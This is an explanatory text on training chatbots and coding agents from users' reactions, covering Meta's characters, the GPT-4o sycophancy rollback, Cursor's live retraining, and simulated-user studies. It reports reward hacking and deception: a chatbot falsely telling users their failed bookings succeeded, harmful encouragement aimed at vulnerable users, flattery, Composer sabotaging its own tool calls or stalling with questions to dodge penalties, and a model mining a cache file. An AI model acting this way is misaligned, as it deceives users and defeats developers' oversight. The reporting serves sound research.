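Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer already has a high helpfulness score, but they leave this idea for future work. A farewell could then still earn a bonus when the user was leaving, but not when the user had just said hello.

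### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

Another team at Meta was more wary of hearts and thumbs. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and eight followed by the spring of 2025. The work therefore overlapped with the heart experiments, although the paper appeared eight months later.

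In each cycle, the team released a version, sampled users' conversations and had trained annotators choose the more engaging of two possible replies. It trained reward models on those choices, used them to train the next version, and tested that version on live users. Using recent conversations made a large difference. When the team trained the same starting model on prompts from users of either the latest version or older ones, the newer prompts raised engagement depth, described below, by 10.6%.

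The live tests ran for seven days, usually with 10% of traffic for the new model and 10% for the old one. The team measured breadth, meaning how regularly people used the characters, and depth, meaning how much active users used them. The largest gains over a previous version were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight public versions as improvements, although one of the seven had slightly lower breadth, within the margin of error. Because these figures measure only use, they don't show whether someone enjoyed a conversation or couldn't stop.

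The eighth was version 12, from November 2024. The reward model scored its answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, compared with 50% to 65% for most successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, version 12 won only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that the chatbot had overfitted, here meaning that it had learned to produce answers that the reward model overrated. They set a win-rate limit of 65% for later versions, with 60% as the ideal.

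That limit is only a rough guide. Version 14 won 68.1% of its comparisons on users' prompts and still had the largest gain in breadth. Annotators' choices were also the main source of reward throughout the project, so version 12 doesn't isolate the effect of users' thumbs. It shows that a chatbot can exploit a reward model even when trained people supplied most of the judgements.

### Four biases in users' reactions

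The team had separately trained models to predict what users would do after a reply, such as continue the conversation within ten minutes, send a heart or press thumbs-up. It found four biases that made these predictions unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning.

Two of them arose from when users gave their thumbs-up. Users often ignored a clarifying question and rated the final answer instead, so the reward model scored a long answer higher than a question that might have led to a better one. They also tended to react at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery were common. The same pattern taught Meta's other chatbot to say goodbye.

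The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varied by activity, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can therefore predict reactions quite well just by recognising the activity, without learning which of two replies to the same message is better. It can also use earlier parts of the conversation in this way, because a user who was already pleased was likely to approve of whatever came next.

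These shortcuts may have inflated one of the heart model's test results. The model had an 85% chance of scoring a random reply with a heart above a random reply without one, but the two replies usually came from different conversations, so part of that figure could have come from recognising the topic. The 0.95 correlation is stronger evidence, because every version answered the same prompts.

After version 12 failed, Nie and colleagues kept only the predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation, and used them only to help choose training examples. The model wrote several answers to a prompt, and the researchers ranked them using both these predictions and the annotators' preferences. In the heart experiment, by contrast, predicted hearts were the only reward on a separate set of prompts.

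Although their conclusions differ, both papers found that reactions could predict how well a new version would do, and that training on them encouraged reward hacking. But they measured success differently. Han and colleagues counted hearts, the same reaction they had trained on, and didn't report whether people in the live test came back more often to the versions trained on hearts than to the baseline.

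### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency to affirm a user's stance even when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgement. Some researchers use the word more broadly, for example for undeserved praise of a piece of work, but agreeing with a user who is right doesn't count.

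OpenAI typically tests many small changes separately and then combines them in one update. This update changed how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, and it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI was already combining several rewards, so the new one changed the balance between them.

The weight given to users' thumbs ratings can change which answers training favors. Suppose, as an invented example, that a frank answer scores 0.3 higher than a flattering one on the main reward but 0.5 lower on the thumbs. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs 0.2, the frank answer scores 0.14 higher overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher, and training starts to favor it instead.

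The update did well in OpenAI's tests on prepared questions, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no specific test for it before release. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, and later said that this was the wrong decision.

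In its trials with users, OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how people use the product. If flattery attracts thumbs-up, training on thumbs ratings will produce more of it, and the more flattering model will then score better in a trial that counts those ratings. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model differently.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts into the context of every conversation. This reduced the problem without changing any of the model's weights. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

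OpenAI blamed the thumbs more in its first account than in its second. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The longer account, published on 2 May, is more cautious. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have contributed to sycophancy in combination. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much difference the thumbs made.

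### Do users reward agreement?

One explanation for the GPT-4o episode is that people prefer to hear that they are right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues tested this in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), using three sets of human choices between answers. One came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote for the better of two answers. The other two came from recruited raters. HH-RLHF raters picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves, and Community Alignment raters in five countries made choices meant to reflect diverse values.

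A language model then graded how strongly each answer agreed with the user and judged whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

| User's claim | Chatbot Arena visitors | HH-RLHF raters | Community Alignment raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
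| Valid, about facts | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement was weak, and much of it was for agreement with people who were right. The website's visitors showed no more of it than the HH-RLHF raters. The large difference appears when the user is wrong about a moral or personal matter, as when somebody insists that a quarrel was entirely the other person's fault. The three groups judged different conversations, and this is one category among many, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of being a user. But OpenAI said that before the update it had paid too little attention to people's use of the chatbot for personal advice.

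Hired raters can reward agreement too. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of HH-RLHF, which found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

A model can also become sycophantic before it learns from anyone's preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in three open models at each stage of training. After training on worked examples but before training on preferences, every model scored at least 92% as high as it did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These models learned from prepared sets of preferred and rejected answers, so thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a product's users could still have a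 larger effect. But the result suggests that leaving those ratings out of GPT-4o's training would not have removed all of its sycophancy.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, because it would be hard to justify training a chatbot purely for approval and then letting vulnerable people use it. One language model played the users and rated the replies of the chatbot, a second model that had already had safety training. The chatbot learned from the ratings, then repeated the process with more simulated users. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics.

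Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Where users approved of encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage plans that would hurt them. In the booking conversations, the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot reported the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. A real traveller might give a thumbs-up and not find out about the error until they reached the airport.

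The researchers then made the conversations about personal problems more realistic, so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Each user's description contained hints about their character, and the chatbot learned to use them to give harmful encouragement to the 2% and sound advice to everyone else. Both groups approved of the responses they received, so feedback from the other 98% did not discourage the harmful encouragement. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original.

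Adding ordinary safety examples did little to prevent the problem, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking case, this filtering stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of their trips instead.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad answers, so the experiments show what training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues expect hired raters to be harder to exploit individually, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general, but it can't adapt them to one rater's weaknesses as it could with a user, who reveals a good deal in their messages.

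### What real thumbs reward

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. It used an automated classifier to look for conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, replacing their moral judgement or taking over personal decisions. Examples from the wider study include confirming a user's story of persecution and writing every message a user sent to a romantic partner.

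Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, which users hadn't necessarily rated, fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe risk of distorted beliefs.

Approval fell in some cases once the consequences were known. The share of thumbs-up was well below average when users appeared to have acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that didn't fit their own values, and often regretted it. But it stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, probably because they still held it.

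The study didn't train a model on these ratings, and it can't show that the risky behaviour caused the approval. Each thumb applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Even so, if users had disliked this behaviour when they saw it, their ratings should have been lower. A developer who rewarded thumbs-up ratings without other safeguards could end up encouraging it.

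### The case for asking users

Han and colleagues argue that hired raters follow researchers' guidelines and may not share ordinary users' aims. InstructGPT's contractors, for example, had to guess what a customer wanted. Users' reactions cost almost nothing to collect, and they cover languages and situations that a small team of raters may miss.

Meta's social characters, for example, often replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi, and the reward model was biased towards the English replies. The team found the failures in users' conversations, collected new comparisons to correct the bias, and reduced the error rate on a set of difficult cases from 75% to 1.5%. They didn't need to use users' approval as a reward to fix the problem.

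Complaints may be more useful than praise. OpenAI still considers thumbs data valuable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It was also monitoring user feedback, among other signals, when it realised that the GPT-4o update had failed. Developers can investigate complaints without training a model to avoid every reply people dislike. Such training would also discourage justified refusals and unwelcome truths.

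Much of the disagreement about approval as a reward is about whether people approve of the same things immediately and later. In Silver and Sutton's example, the user had eaten the cake before judging it, but a user who gives a cake recipe a thumbs-up in a chat has usually not baked the cake yet. Like a rater, that user is judging the answer before seeing the result. The user knows better than a rater what they wanted, but may have spent less time checking the answer.

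Developers could wait for later evidence. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is harder to use as a reward, because whether someone returns next week depends on much more than one reply. Han and colleagues also warn that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict. And returning doesn't prove that the chatbot helped, since a person who has come to depend on it for every decision will also return.

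## A coding assistant retrained on live use within hours

Users of Meta's chatbot gave a heart to about one reply in 1,000. A code editor gets a response to almost every suggestion, because the programmer either accepts the code or keeps typing. Cursor, which makes such an editor, has used these responses to retrain its models several times a day, so what its users do changes the models' weights within hours. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the editor is now called Grok Build, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026).

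### When to show nothing

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit in the Cursor code editor. Whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, the model makes a prediction and may display it, and the programmer can accept it by pressing Tab. In September 2025 it was handling more than 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain.

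Wrong suggestions distract programmers, and sometimes no model could predict the right one, because nothing on the screen reveals what the programmer will do next. Tab therefore has to learn when to show nothing. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a rival product, added a small separate model to make this decision. It used 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, to score each suggestion, and hid any that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to decide, so it designed the reward to teach Tab when to show a suggestion.

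In Cursor's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. One acceptance pays for exactly three rejections, so suggestions break even when users accept one in four. If p is the chance of acceptance, then:

expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, so it is worth showing. One with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15, so showing nothing is better. The same method works for any threshold t, with a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection.

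The model doesn't need to be given these probabilities. If Tab shows the suggestion with a 10% chance of acceptance 100 times, ten acceptances add 7.5 to the total reward and ninety rejections subtract 22.5. The policy gradient therefore makes that suggestion less likely and showing nothing more likely. Cursor presumes that the model develops some internal estimate of whether the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%, though it isn't trained to output one.

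The weakness of this simple reward is that an accepted bracket earns as much as an accepted function. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally built Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then found that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters the programmer keeps. Unlike the example, Cursor's actual reward takes into account the size of a suggestion and the chance to jump to other places in the code and suggest more.

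### A new version every two hours

Policy gradients need fresh data, so Cursor releases each new checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, to its users and sees how they respond. In September 2025, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in two hours, although Cursor can't train on all of them. According to Jackson and colleagues, most other companies trained on fixed datasets or used paid raters, and gave users a new model every few months.

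The resulting model became the default in Cursor. It made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted the ones it made at a 28% higher rate. A higher rate could just mean that the model had become timid, but the two figures together rule out most of that worry. If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30 of them, the new one would make 79 in the same period and users would accept about 30. The useful suggestions stayed and about 21 unwanted ones disappeared. (The 30% is an invented starting point, but the number of acceptances comes out almost unchanged whatever the starting rate.)

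Pressing Tab to accept a suggestion is a quick judgement. A user may accept code that is nearly right because fixing it is easier than typing it, or may delete it a minute later.

### From suggestions to whole tasks

Composer, Cursor's agent, does much longer jobs. When a programmer asks it to fix a bug, for example, it reads files, edits them and runs commands before reporting back. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding sessions, much like those used for Beam. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes rewards for correct and concise code, further rewards for style and communication, and penalties for habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished.

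GRPO can magnify small rewards for behavior such as tidiness because it divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. If eight attempts all solve the task and one earns an extra 0.01 for tidiness, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a correct answer gets when the other seven are wrong. Cursor dropped the division for this reason. It also had to keep adding rewards as new habits appeared, for example when Composer began to write long stretches of reasoning in code comments.

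All of these rewards are Cursor's guesses about what programmers like. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company began to train on real sessions as well. Their reason is that a computer is far easier to simulate than the person using it. A simulated machine can run the same commands as a real one, but a model that simulates programmers will get some of their behavior wrong.

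Real requests are also vaguer than most test questions. Cursor takes the tasks in its benchmark, CursorBench, from its engineers' sessions. The median task description is 390 characters, versus 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks Cursor uses for comparison. Yet the median solution changes 181 lines of code, while solutions in two widely used public benchmarks change 7 to 10. Such short requests leave the agent a lot to work out, and users may only discover what they wanted when they see the result.

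Even a user's computer is hard to simulate perfectly. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor stressed that the simulation must match the user's machine as closely as possible, because the model can sometimes tell that it is in a simulation. Real sessions avoid both the imperfect copy and the risk that the model detects it.

### The five-hour cycle

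Each round of live training starts with billions of tokens from sessions with the current checkpoint. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, calculates how to adjust all the weights, and runs the new version through its tests, including CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become worse in some unexpected way. If the new version passes, Cursor releases it. The process takes about five hours, so the data comes entirely or almost entirely from the version in training. Individual reactions are noisy, so Cursor needs large batches of them to make progress.

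Cursor tested the method live on Composer 1.5. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

Those are modest gains, and Cursor gives neither the starting rates nor the margins of error. The large drop in delay also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because people may complain less when they wait less. The first measure does have an advantage over a thumbs-up, because a programmer can run the code before deciding whether to keep it. The reaction can therefore reflect what the edit did as well as how it looked. This works only for faults that show up quickly, since Composer typically got its feedback within an hour at the time, and a security hole can go unnoticed for much longer.

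### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and sometimes a call doesn't work. Cursor at first threw these examples away. Composer then learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant has a 20% chance of completing a task, and that success earns 1 and failure −1. Trying then earns −0.6 on average. Each failed attempt makes that kind of attempt less likely and everything else more likely, including a broken call. Training never made broken calls less likely directly, because Cursor discarded them before they could earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call would then earn −1, so trying would be the better choice.

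The second hack was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question. Cursor wanted some questions, since they often help when a request is unclear. But because of a quirk in the reward, asking another question never became a worse choice than making a risky edit, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through its monitoring and changed the reward to stop it. Meta's chatbots, trained on heart reactions, had learned to ask fewer questions, so whether a model learns to ask more or fewer can depend on which reaction the developer rewards.

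Both hacks resemble behavior that Cursor had deliberately taught Tab. Tab earns zero reward for showing nothing, so it learns to show nothing when a suggestion is unlikely to be accepted. That suits Tab because users haven't asked for its suggestions, but a user who gives Composer a job wants a result. In both hacks, the reward accidentally let Composer decline without a penalty.

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since any step from data collection to the reward formula can contain a mistake. But they argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In simulation, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score, whereas real users notice when their work isn't done, so each hack serves as a bug report. They add that if the reward "truly captures what users want", a higher reward by definition means a better model.

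That argument depends mostly on its "if". The users who tried OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o liked it, and their approval helped get it released. Programmers probably catch more problems, because broken code tends to fail visibly, but Cursor discovered the excess of questions through its own monitoring. Developers can monitor simulations too. When a later model, Composer 2.5, recovered a deleted piece of code from a leftover cache file in its training environment, Cursor found out with automated monitoring tools.

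### The user as environment and judge

Jackson and colleagues describe Composer's environment as including both the computer that runs its commands and the person who directs it. That person's reactions also supply the reward. Michie was part of his machine's environment, but the rules of noughts and crosses decided the reward. InstructGPT's contractors only judged its outputs. When a programmer types "no, use the function we already have", the message gives Composer its next instruction and is also evidence that its last edit was wrong.

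An agent trained this way can get more reward by writing better code or by changing what the user does next. The unnecessary questions changed what the user did next, because the user answered them instead of judging an edit. A confident summary might do the same if it persuades a hurried programmer to keep an edit without reading it. Cursor's post reports no such case, but that edit would register as a success in a count of surviving edits.

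An agent can persuade a person to change what they want, which it can't do with a fixed reward model or a test suite. The person may change their mind for a good reason or because the agent wore them down, and their reaction may look the same to the training system in both cases.

### Whose sessions count

Cursor uses none of a user's data for training when Privacy Mode is on, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. When it is off, Cursor may store and train on the user's code, prompts and actions in the editor. Privacy Mode is on by default for teams, and Cursor's *Privacy and data* says administrators can stop members from turning it off.

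The reactions that shape the model therefore probably come more from individuals and small projects than from large companies, whose code may follow different conventions. Cursor releases one set of weights at a time, so other users' habits could change the assistant a bank's programmers use, while the programmers' own complaints had no effect on it. Cursor was exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work, which would need data from those groups.

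The setting also doesn't cover every product. Grok Bot, a personal AI agent that Cursor developed for SpaceX, has its own data flows. In the weeks before its August 2026 launch, Cursor engineers found a possible problem, and staff looked into whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for AI training, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*.

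### What people write next

Counting each dissatisfied message as one mark against the model discards its content, which often explains what went wrong. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had a language model sort the user messages in a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. In about 26.5% of the messages, users tried an earlier request again with some feedback, such as a correction or an added detail. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were retries with feedback, so in long conversations people were mostly still trying to get what they had asked for.

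Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used these messages to make training pairs. A model rewrote its poor answer with the help of the user's complaint, and training then favoured the rewrite over the original. They discarded rewrites that a reward model scored lower than the original, because some complaints lead to worse answers. However, they had replaced ChatGPT's answers with ones from a small Llama model and kept the users' messages, so a complaint could refer to a fault that the new answer didn't have.

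### Scoring an answer in hindsight

A model can also learn from a complaint without writing a new answer. Chatbots usually do better once they have read the complaint, but that improvement normally ends with the conversation. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train the improvement into the model's weights.

In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants the answer YES or NO. The model replies "YES, water is wet." The user objects that they said YES or NO only. The method then takes these steps:

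1. The model goes back to its original answer and calculates how likely each word was, given the conversation up to that point.
2. It calculates the same probabilities again, but this time the prompt also includes the user's objection, presented as a message from the future.
3. Words that have become more likely get a positive score, and words that have become less likely get a negative one.
4. A policy gradient update changes the weights accordingly, so that the model would answer better without seeing the objection.

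The score for word i (strictly, token i) is:

A_i = log( π_θ(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π_θ(y_i | x, y_<i) )

- x is the conversation before the answer, and o is the user's next message.
- y_i is the word in question, and y_<i stands for the words of the answer that come before it.
- A_i takes the place of r − b in Williams's rule.

With invented probabilities, the first three tokens might score as follows:

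| Token | Probability before the objection | Probability after it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 80% | 88% | +0.10 |
| , (comma) | 70% | 7% | −2.30 |
| water | 50% | 25% | −0.69 |

The method puts most of the blame on the comma, because the answer should have stopped there. A thumbs-down on the whole answer would have made "YES" less likely too, even though the user didn't object to it. The method assigns credit or blame to each word separately, without a reward model.

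The method also works fairly well when users change the subject. If a user asks for an email and then asks what 27 times 4 is, the second message hardly changes the probabilities of the words in the email, so the scores are close to zero.

### Results from other models' conversations

For the main test, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 14,000 logged conversations containing some 50,000 user replies. The conversations came from a set filtered to keep exchanges with signs of feedback. The researchers repeated the training with an unfiltered random sample of the same size. The table gives the model's scores in percent.

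| Test | Before | After filtered conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard mathematics and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The filtered conversations improved scores on every test, but only by one to three points. Random conversations produced smaller gains and made the model slightly worse at mathematics and coding. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on general requests but lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding.

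The answers in those logs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so Qwen learned from complaints about other models' answers. The researchers didn't have the old models' probabilities, so they couldn't apply the usual correction for off-policy data. Simple imitation doesn't explain the gains, because training Qwen3-4B to copy the logged answers lowered its score on general requests from 37.9 to 18.9. The users' replies therefore contained something useful, but the test doesn't show what happens when a model keeps learning from its own users.

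The researchers used simulated users for that. One preferred short, casual summaries for beginners. The trained model's summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges, and more than 95% of the time after 200. When the researchers reversed a user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new ones. Language models wrote the replies and judged the results in these experiments.

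A model that adapts this readily to complaints will also adapt to bad ones. If enough users object to a warning about mixing medicines, the warning becomes less likely in hindsight, and training removes it for other users too. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to steer the model toward harm. They suggest that the hindsight prompt could include principles for interpreting what users write, but they didn't test this.

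Cursor used a similar method for Composer 2.5. When the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, that one error among hundreds of calls barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, recalculates the probabilities with the hint included, and trains the model towards them for that turn only. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company creates these hints itself, so the method corrects faults that the developer has chosen and doesn't involve users.

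### Weights against notes

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a user's reply in two ways. A judging model uses the reply to score the previous answer +1, −1 or 0. If the reply also contains a real correction, the judge condenses it into a hint, and the system compares probabilities with and without that hint. "Thanks, looks good" produces only a score, but "you should have checked the file first" produces a score and a hint.

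The researchers tested the system on three simulated users who worked on school mathematics. A student wanted homework that didn't look machine-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted warm comments. They counted how many sessions it took for the model's first reply to meet each user's wishes in three consecutive sessions.

| Method | Three users share one model | Each user has a separate model |
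|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints, changing the weights | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only, changing the weights | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only, changing the weights | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Stored notes (Mem0) | 14.5 | 15.1 |

With a separate model for each user, retraining was no faster than keeping notes. It was faster when the three users shared a model, perhaps because lessons from one job helped with the others. Sharing was easy in this case, however, because each user had a different task, so the request indicated whose preferences applied. If two teachers had wanted opposite styles of comments, their feedback would have pushed the shared model's weights in opposite directions, whereas separate notes could have served both.

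### Simulated users

Simulated users cost little, can't be harmed and can repeat a conversation thousands of times, but they are too easy to please. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report that an agent built on GPT-5.5 succeeded at a set of customer-service tasks 63.6% of the time with real users, and between 82.4% and 84.4% of the time when three leading language models played the users. Developers train such models to be clear and helpful, while real customers are often unclear and unhelpful.

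Phan and colleagues therefore trained a model specifically to play users. It learned from human conversations, including some in which people had recorded why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. It also practised 13 ways users can be awkward, such as hiding what they really care about or gradually changing the requirements. Agents trained with this simulator averaged 29.5 across eight tasks, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The advantage held with all nine simulated users in the test, none of which the agents had encountered in training. No real people took part in the comparison, so it shows that the agents were better prepared for unfamiliar simulated users, but only suggests that they would be better prepared for real customers.

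A simulation also lets researchers separate the user's two roles. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, trained customer-service agents with a final reward based on whether the database records ended up correct. They added a smaller reward for each stretch of work, which depended on how the simulated user reacted to it. A reaction counted as +1 if the user confirmed a proposal or supplied details the agent had asked for, and as −1 if the user challenged a proposal or asked for clarification.

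Across nine groups of tasks, the extra reward raised the average success rate from 34.7% to 40.6% for a model with 8 billion weights, and from 42.5% to 52.7% for one with 14 billion. Most of the gain came from telephone support, and results for some retail tasks got worse. With the smaller model, replacing the reactions with random ones removed the gain, so the content of the reactions mattered.

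The simulated user attached a private label to each message, such as "confirm" or "challenge", which a real customer wouldn't do. A change of mind also counted against the agent, although it may have had nothing to do with the agent's work. Because reactions are rough evidence, Zhao and colleagues gave them at most half the weight of the final result, so that pleasing the customer couldn't easily make up for a wrong booking.

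## What happens to a message sent to a chatbot

Cursor can change its model's weights a few hours after a programmer complains. General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can respond to a correction immediately, without any change to their weights. Suppose a user asks one of them when Michie first described MENACE in print. The chatbot answers 1963, the date of a later paper, and the user replies, "No, it was 1961." The chatbot apologises and uses the right date for the rest of the conversation. The correction may have no further effect, or it may help train a later version of the model.

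### While the chatbot answers

The model's weights stay the same throughout this exchange. In *Training is not the same as chatting*, Willison (2024) quotes Jason Clinton, an engineer at Anthropic, who explained that the model is a file that tens of thousands of identical servers load, and that it never changes once loaded.

The correction works through the context, which now contains the question, the wrong date and the user's objection. After that text, the model is much more likely to continue with "1961" than "1963". Someone else who asks the same question a second later starts with a context that lacks the objection, and may well get the wrong date.

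The correction can also disappear within a single conversation. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens, so the chatbot may lose details from the beginning of a conversation that exceeds the limit. Willison had heard from people who spent weeks pasting information into ChatGPT, trying to train a better chatbot. Their work was wasted because each new chat started without that information.

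### A note for later conversations

ChatGPT's memory feature can carry information from one conversation to another by storing a short note, such as the user's name or a preference. It might not store the date of a paper, but it could store "is writing about Donald Michie". Users can read and edit these notes. A mistake they don't notice can keep affecting their later conversations, but not other users' conversations.

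Choosing what to write down is difficult because an agent doesn't yet know what it will need. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes a process called "dreaming", which helps Claude organise its memory and correct mistakes in it. Anthropic classes this as context engineering, which means choosing the text that a model receives rather than changing the model itself.

### Permission to train

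The company also stores the conversation. Google, for example, keeps Gemini chats for 18 months by default, and users can change this to 3 months, 36 months or no limit. Whether a company may train on a stored chat depends mainly on the type of account and its settings.

The table gives the rules for personal accounts. They come from OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and its accompanying answers. Meta's rules come from a November 2025 article by the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

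| Company | Date of rules | May it train on chats? | How to prevent it | What a submitted rating does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2026 | Yes, unless the user opts out | Opt out, or use a temporary chat | Allows training on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out |
| Anthropic | August 2026 | Yes, if the user allows it | Turn off the setting, or use an incognito chat | Allows training on the whole conversation, which Anthropic keeps for up to five years |
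| Google | October 2026 | Yes, while "Keep activity" is on | Turn off "Keep activity", or use a temporary chat | Allows use of the last 24 hours of chats, even with "Keep activity" off |
| Meta | November 2025 | Yes | No opt-out for people who use the chatbot | Meta has trained chatbots on hearts |

Under these rules, rating a reply can make more of a conversation available for training than typing a complaint does. If a ChatGPT user has opted out of training, OpenAI doesn't train on a typed correction such as "No, it was 1961", but if the user presses thumbs-down under the wrong date, it may train on the entire conversation, including anything personal from earlier on. At Google, the material sent with a rating can include uploaded files and content from connected apps.

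The settings have exceptions too. Anthropic may train misuse-detection models on conversations that its safety systems have flagged, whatever the user has chosen. Google's settings don't stop it from turning chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on chats only if users had explicitly opted in. MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) reported that existing users had to choose by 28 September whether to allow training in order to keep using Claude. If they agreed, Anthropic would keep their data for five years.

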